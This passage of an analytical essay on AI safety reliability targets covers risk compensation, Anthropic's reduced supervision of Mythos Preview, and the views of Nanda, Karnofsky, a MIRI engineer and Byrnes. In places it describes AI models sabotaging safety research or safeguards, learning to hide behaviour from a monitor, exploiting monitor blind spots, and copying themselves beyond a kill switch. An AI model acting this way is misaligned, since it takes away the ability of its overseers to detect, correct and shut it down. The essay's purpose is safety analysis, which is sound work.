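| 99% | 100-fold | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold | 0.03% |

People respond to how safe they think a system is, so an overestimated safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose a company believes its 90 percent safeguard is 99.9 percent reliable and increases exposure a hundredfold. It expects the risk to fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but the risk rises to about 65 percent.

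In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell uses a simple model to show how safety work can increase risk even if nobody is mistaken. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and a company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The company values survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. It therefore maximises

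e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. The table shows the result when k is 1. In the last column, C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work S | Chance of survival, no cap on C | Chance of survival, C capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |

With little safety work, AI is so dangerous that the company deploys nothing. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which lowers the chance of survival. Further safety work raises it again only once the company has no more capability to add. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work did reduce crashes, because pilots had little to gain from recklessness.

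The percentages come from a formula that Trammell chose for simplicity, so they aren't forecasts. The useful result is that compensation is strongest where fear of an accident makes people do far less than they otherwise would. One reader objected that AI developers show little such restraint, so safety work can't reduce it much. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thinks this could change once a system offers enormous benefits at a large risk.

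Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had largely offset new car safety rules by driving more dangerously. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* cites later findings that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. It also cites a study of NASCAR racing, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased accidents per race. Trammell acknowledges that many other studies found little or no compensation, but he thinks some compensation may appear only after a long delay.

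*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of competition between AI companies, concludes that compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety technology but doesn't eliminate them. That fits the racing result, in which drivers had more accidents but far fewer serious injuries. But racing drivers bear much of the danger themselves, whereas an AI company imposes most of it on other people, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

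### Less supervision for a better-behaved model

Anthropic has described giving a model more freedom because it behaved better. In April 2026 the company gave selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the model its best-aligned up to then and says the company had improved its monitoring since the previous model. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than its predecessors, and people used it more autonomously.

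In an explanation of the heavier use quoted in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, Anthropic said that staff gave the model more access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models because it had proved so reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably by taking them on harder climbs.

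If a new model misbehaves a third as often per task as the old one but does five times as much unsupervised work, total misbehaviour will rise to about 1.7 times the old level. Anthropic published no figures that would allow this calculation for Mythos Preview. It also didn't separate the effect of good behaviour from that of greater ability, which would have increased the model's use anyway. Anthropic reduced one kind of exposure by limiting outside access, while increasing another. The case is good evidence that risk compensation happens at an AI company, but it doesn't show how much of the safety gain was lost.

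Trammell suggests favouring safety work on systems that companies will deploy anyway over work that makes a more dangerous system look acceptable. Limits on capability would help too, because they stop a company from offsetting the added safety by building a more powerful system. Tests that show a company its system is riskier than it thought could make it more cautious.

### Nanda's three options

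Nanda describes three options if safeguards against superintelligence fall short: not build it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods, or deploy it anyway and accept the risk. Whichever option people choose, he wants them to improve their odds as much as possible in the meantime.

One option is to refrain from building superintelligence unless the safeguards are highly reliable. This works only if everyone able to build it refrains, and it gives up benefits that might justify some risk.

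Relying on AI researchers postpones the decision, but those researchers could be dangerous too. The risks Anthropic considers in its report on Mythos Preview include a model deliberately doing poor safety research or sabotaging particular projects. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI researchers have sabotaged a new safeguard, and a sabotaged safeguard always fails, then the chance of failure from sabotage alone is ten times what a 99.9 percent target allows. So this option is still a gamble, though against an opponent that people have a better chance of catching.

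Imperfect safeguards could help a great deal at that stage. Suppose a monitor catches each harmful act with a probability of only 50 percent, and an AI needs ten separate acts to carry out its plan. If the detections are independent, the chance that it completes the plan unnoticed is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

If a monitor has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each act, it has a 99.9 percent chance of exposing a plan that takes ten acts. The extra acts don't improve the odds of detection if the AI knows of a blind spot that covers all ten. But even without guaranteeing detection, a 50 percent monitor can serve Nanda's aim of making deception harder and riskier for the AI.

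People who accept the gamble no longer require a safeguard to meet the target, but they can still use the target to measure progress. Halving the chance of failure is worthwhile even if the chance of success stays far below 99.9 percent, though it doesn't make the gamble acceptable to the people exposed to it.

### Karnofsky's case for achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky, who works on risk policy at Anthropic, thinks imperfect measures might be enough. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he argued for cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might copy. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless, but stressed that they are taking far more risk than they should.

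In his hopeful scenario, simple measures are enough to get useful work from AI systems of roughly human ability, and people use those systems for safety research before anyone builds superintelligence. Ten million copies working for six months, each at the pace of one person, would do five million person-years of work. This resembles Nanda's second option and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to check the work.

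Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to company policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), where he explained in a personal capacity why Anthropic had changed its rules. The old policy required safeguards before the company could develop or deploy models above certain capability thresholds, so readers took it as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new policy turns the strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risk it thinks remains, along with a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" targets.

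Karnofsky thinks the old conditions worked when the company could meet them. The requirement to resist jailbreaks for weapons-related requests pushed many departments to cooperate on filters they would otherwise have neglected. He isn't sure this was the best use of their effort, but it did make the models more robust.

The next level appeared to require protecting models from state-backed thieves, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do that without pausing development or severely restricting the models' use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very burdensome measures. Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

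Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of cost to the business, and rejects the idea that only dramatically better safety measures could prevent disaster. The value of a modest improvement depends on the starting odds. Doubling the odds of a good outcome from 1:1 to 2:1 raises its chance from 50 percent to 67 percent, but if the chance starts at 1 percent, doubling the odds raises it only to about 2 percent. People who think disaster is nearly certain therefore have much less reason to value the safeguards that Karnofsky recommends.

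Several readers objected that a commitment isn't real if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Another thought at least one company should have to show that its risk is low, because otherwise releasing models without such proof becomes standard practice. Yet another pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice already lets signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This shows that regulators can adopt a condition, even one without a numerical threshold.

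Karnofsky replies that he never expected voluntary promises to produce a long pause, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies. His argument is strong on how a company should choose its next safety project but much weaker on whether the company should go ahead. An unreachable target may distort a company's priorities, but that doesn't make the remaining risk more acceptable. His employer also benefits from a policy that doesn't commit it to stopping.

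### Safety standards before building

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. In its *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer argues for treating safety as a condition of going ahead. The engineer says mature industries do not begin an operation that could cause a catastrophe unless they can show that it is safe enough. At a well-run refinery, the largest single risk that managers routinely accept is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

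The engineer compares the residual risk with the inherent risk, the risk before anyone acts. The essay puts the inherent risk of extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, the median from a survey, although the engineer thinks it is far higher. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. The residual risk would then be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000.

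That would meet an overall target of 99.9 percent. During the Manhattan Project, though, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million, and the remaining risk here would be about 17 to 330 times that limit. The reductions are rough guesses. They also imply that the engineer considers even a ban imperfect, worth only one or two nines, presumably because someone might break it.

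The best argument for accepting a safeguard that falls short of the target is that many industries matured by operating before they could prove they were safe. Aviation regulators based their risk limit on the accident record of aircraft already in service, and the United States adopted its nuclear safety goals when many reactors were already running. In crewed spaceflight, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance that a mission will kill the crew. But astronauts know the risk and agree to it, and an industry can learn from a crash, which would be impossible after extinction.

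The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use (a flat tyre on a moving car), from hidden failures, which they discover only in an emergency (a flat spare). This distinction matters for Nanda's claim that flawed methods still help. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 kinds of bad behaviour, and a company trains its model until the monitor detects nothing. The ten kinds it cannot detect may remain, and training may have taught the model to hide others, so the lack of detections is almost no evidence of safety.

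*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a short online essay, sets an even stricter standard. Societies come to rely on technologies and struggle to give them up, as Ireland did with the potato before blight destroyed the crop. The essay argues that AI will support more vital functions than any earlier technology, so it must also be more reliable than any of them. Showing that a method works in most situations is not enough. The essay warns that "if your technique mostly works, it will surely fail," because the world will eventually encounter every situation.

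The essay's claim is right for a system that faces many independent demands, any one of which could end in an irreversible catastrophe. It is too strong for failures that people can survive and repair. The essay also requires a technique to counter every possible failure mode, including those nobody has named, and no finite amount of evidence could show that a technique does this. A 99.9 percent target at least gives developers something they could meet. One reader added that self-driving cars show neural networks can reach high reliability with enough work, though a car crash injures or kills a few people, not billions.

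### Byrnes on a task that nobody can specify

Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), used to work at an engineering firm whose products included guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In high-reliability engineering, he explains, a team:

- specifies what the product must do in every situation that matters, and what conditions it must withstand
- understands the product well enough to predict its performance from its parts
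- runs tests that produce detailed measurements, so that any mismatch with the predictions can expose something the team overlooked
- checks every step of construction, within an organisation that takes faults and near misses seriously

These methods can work even if nobody can test the product in its final environment. Byrnes's colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere.

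Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt such practices, starting with a detailed specification. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can write one for the AI he has in mind, which could found and run an innovative company by itself. In 1994, nobody could have given Jeff Bezos instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that can invent the next new kind of business is valuable because it comes up with things nobody has thought of, so nobody can specify its actions in advance.

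Yet Byrnes thinks the practices are necessary, because AI systems will have to behave well without a trial run when they first get a real chance to take power permanently. He suggests that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one or test an AI against it.

Readers proposed specifying only what the AI must not do. One recommended the accident-prevention methods of Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 27-program experiment, which identify unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes answers that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions. If developers could make it follow the spirit of a list, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as a 300-page list.

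Another reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes accepts that this is possible, but compares it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might work 99.99 percent of the time there but only 10 percent of the time at high speed in cold rain. His objection applies less to AI systems kept to narrow tasks, and several readers argued that such systems could be very useful, for example in proving mathematical theorems.

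Developers can also apply high-reliability engineering to the equipment around an AI. One reader proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and is isolated from every network. Engineers can specify and test such a switch without predicting what the AI will do. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* drew a similar lesson from nuclear reactors, some of which have a floor shaped to catch and spread a melted core if every other defence fails. The AI equivalent might be a register of large computing clusters and a plan for disconnecting them.

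The equipment for a simple fallback like this could be 99.9 percent reliable, but people would still have to realise in time that they need it. It also won't help if the AI has already copied itself to computers that the switch doesn't control.
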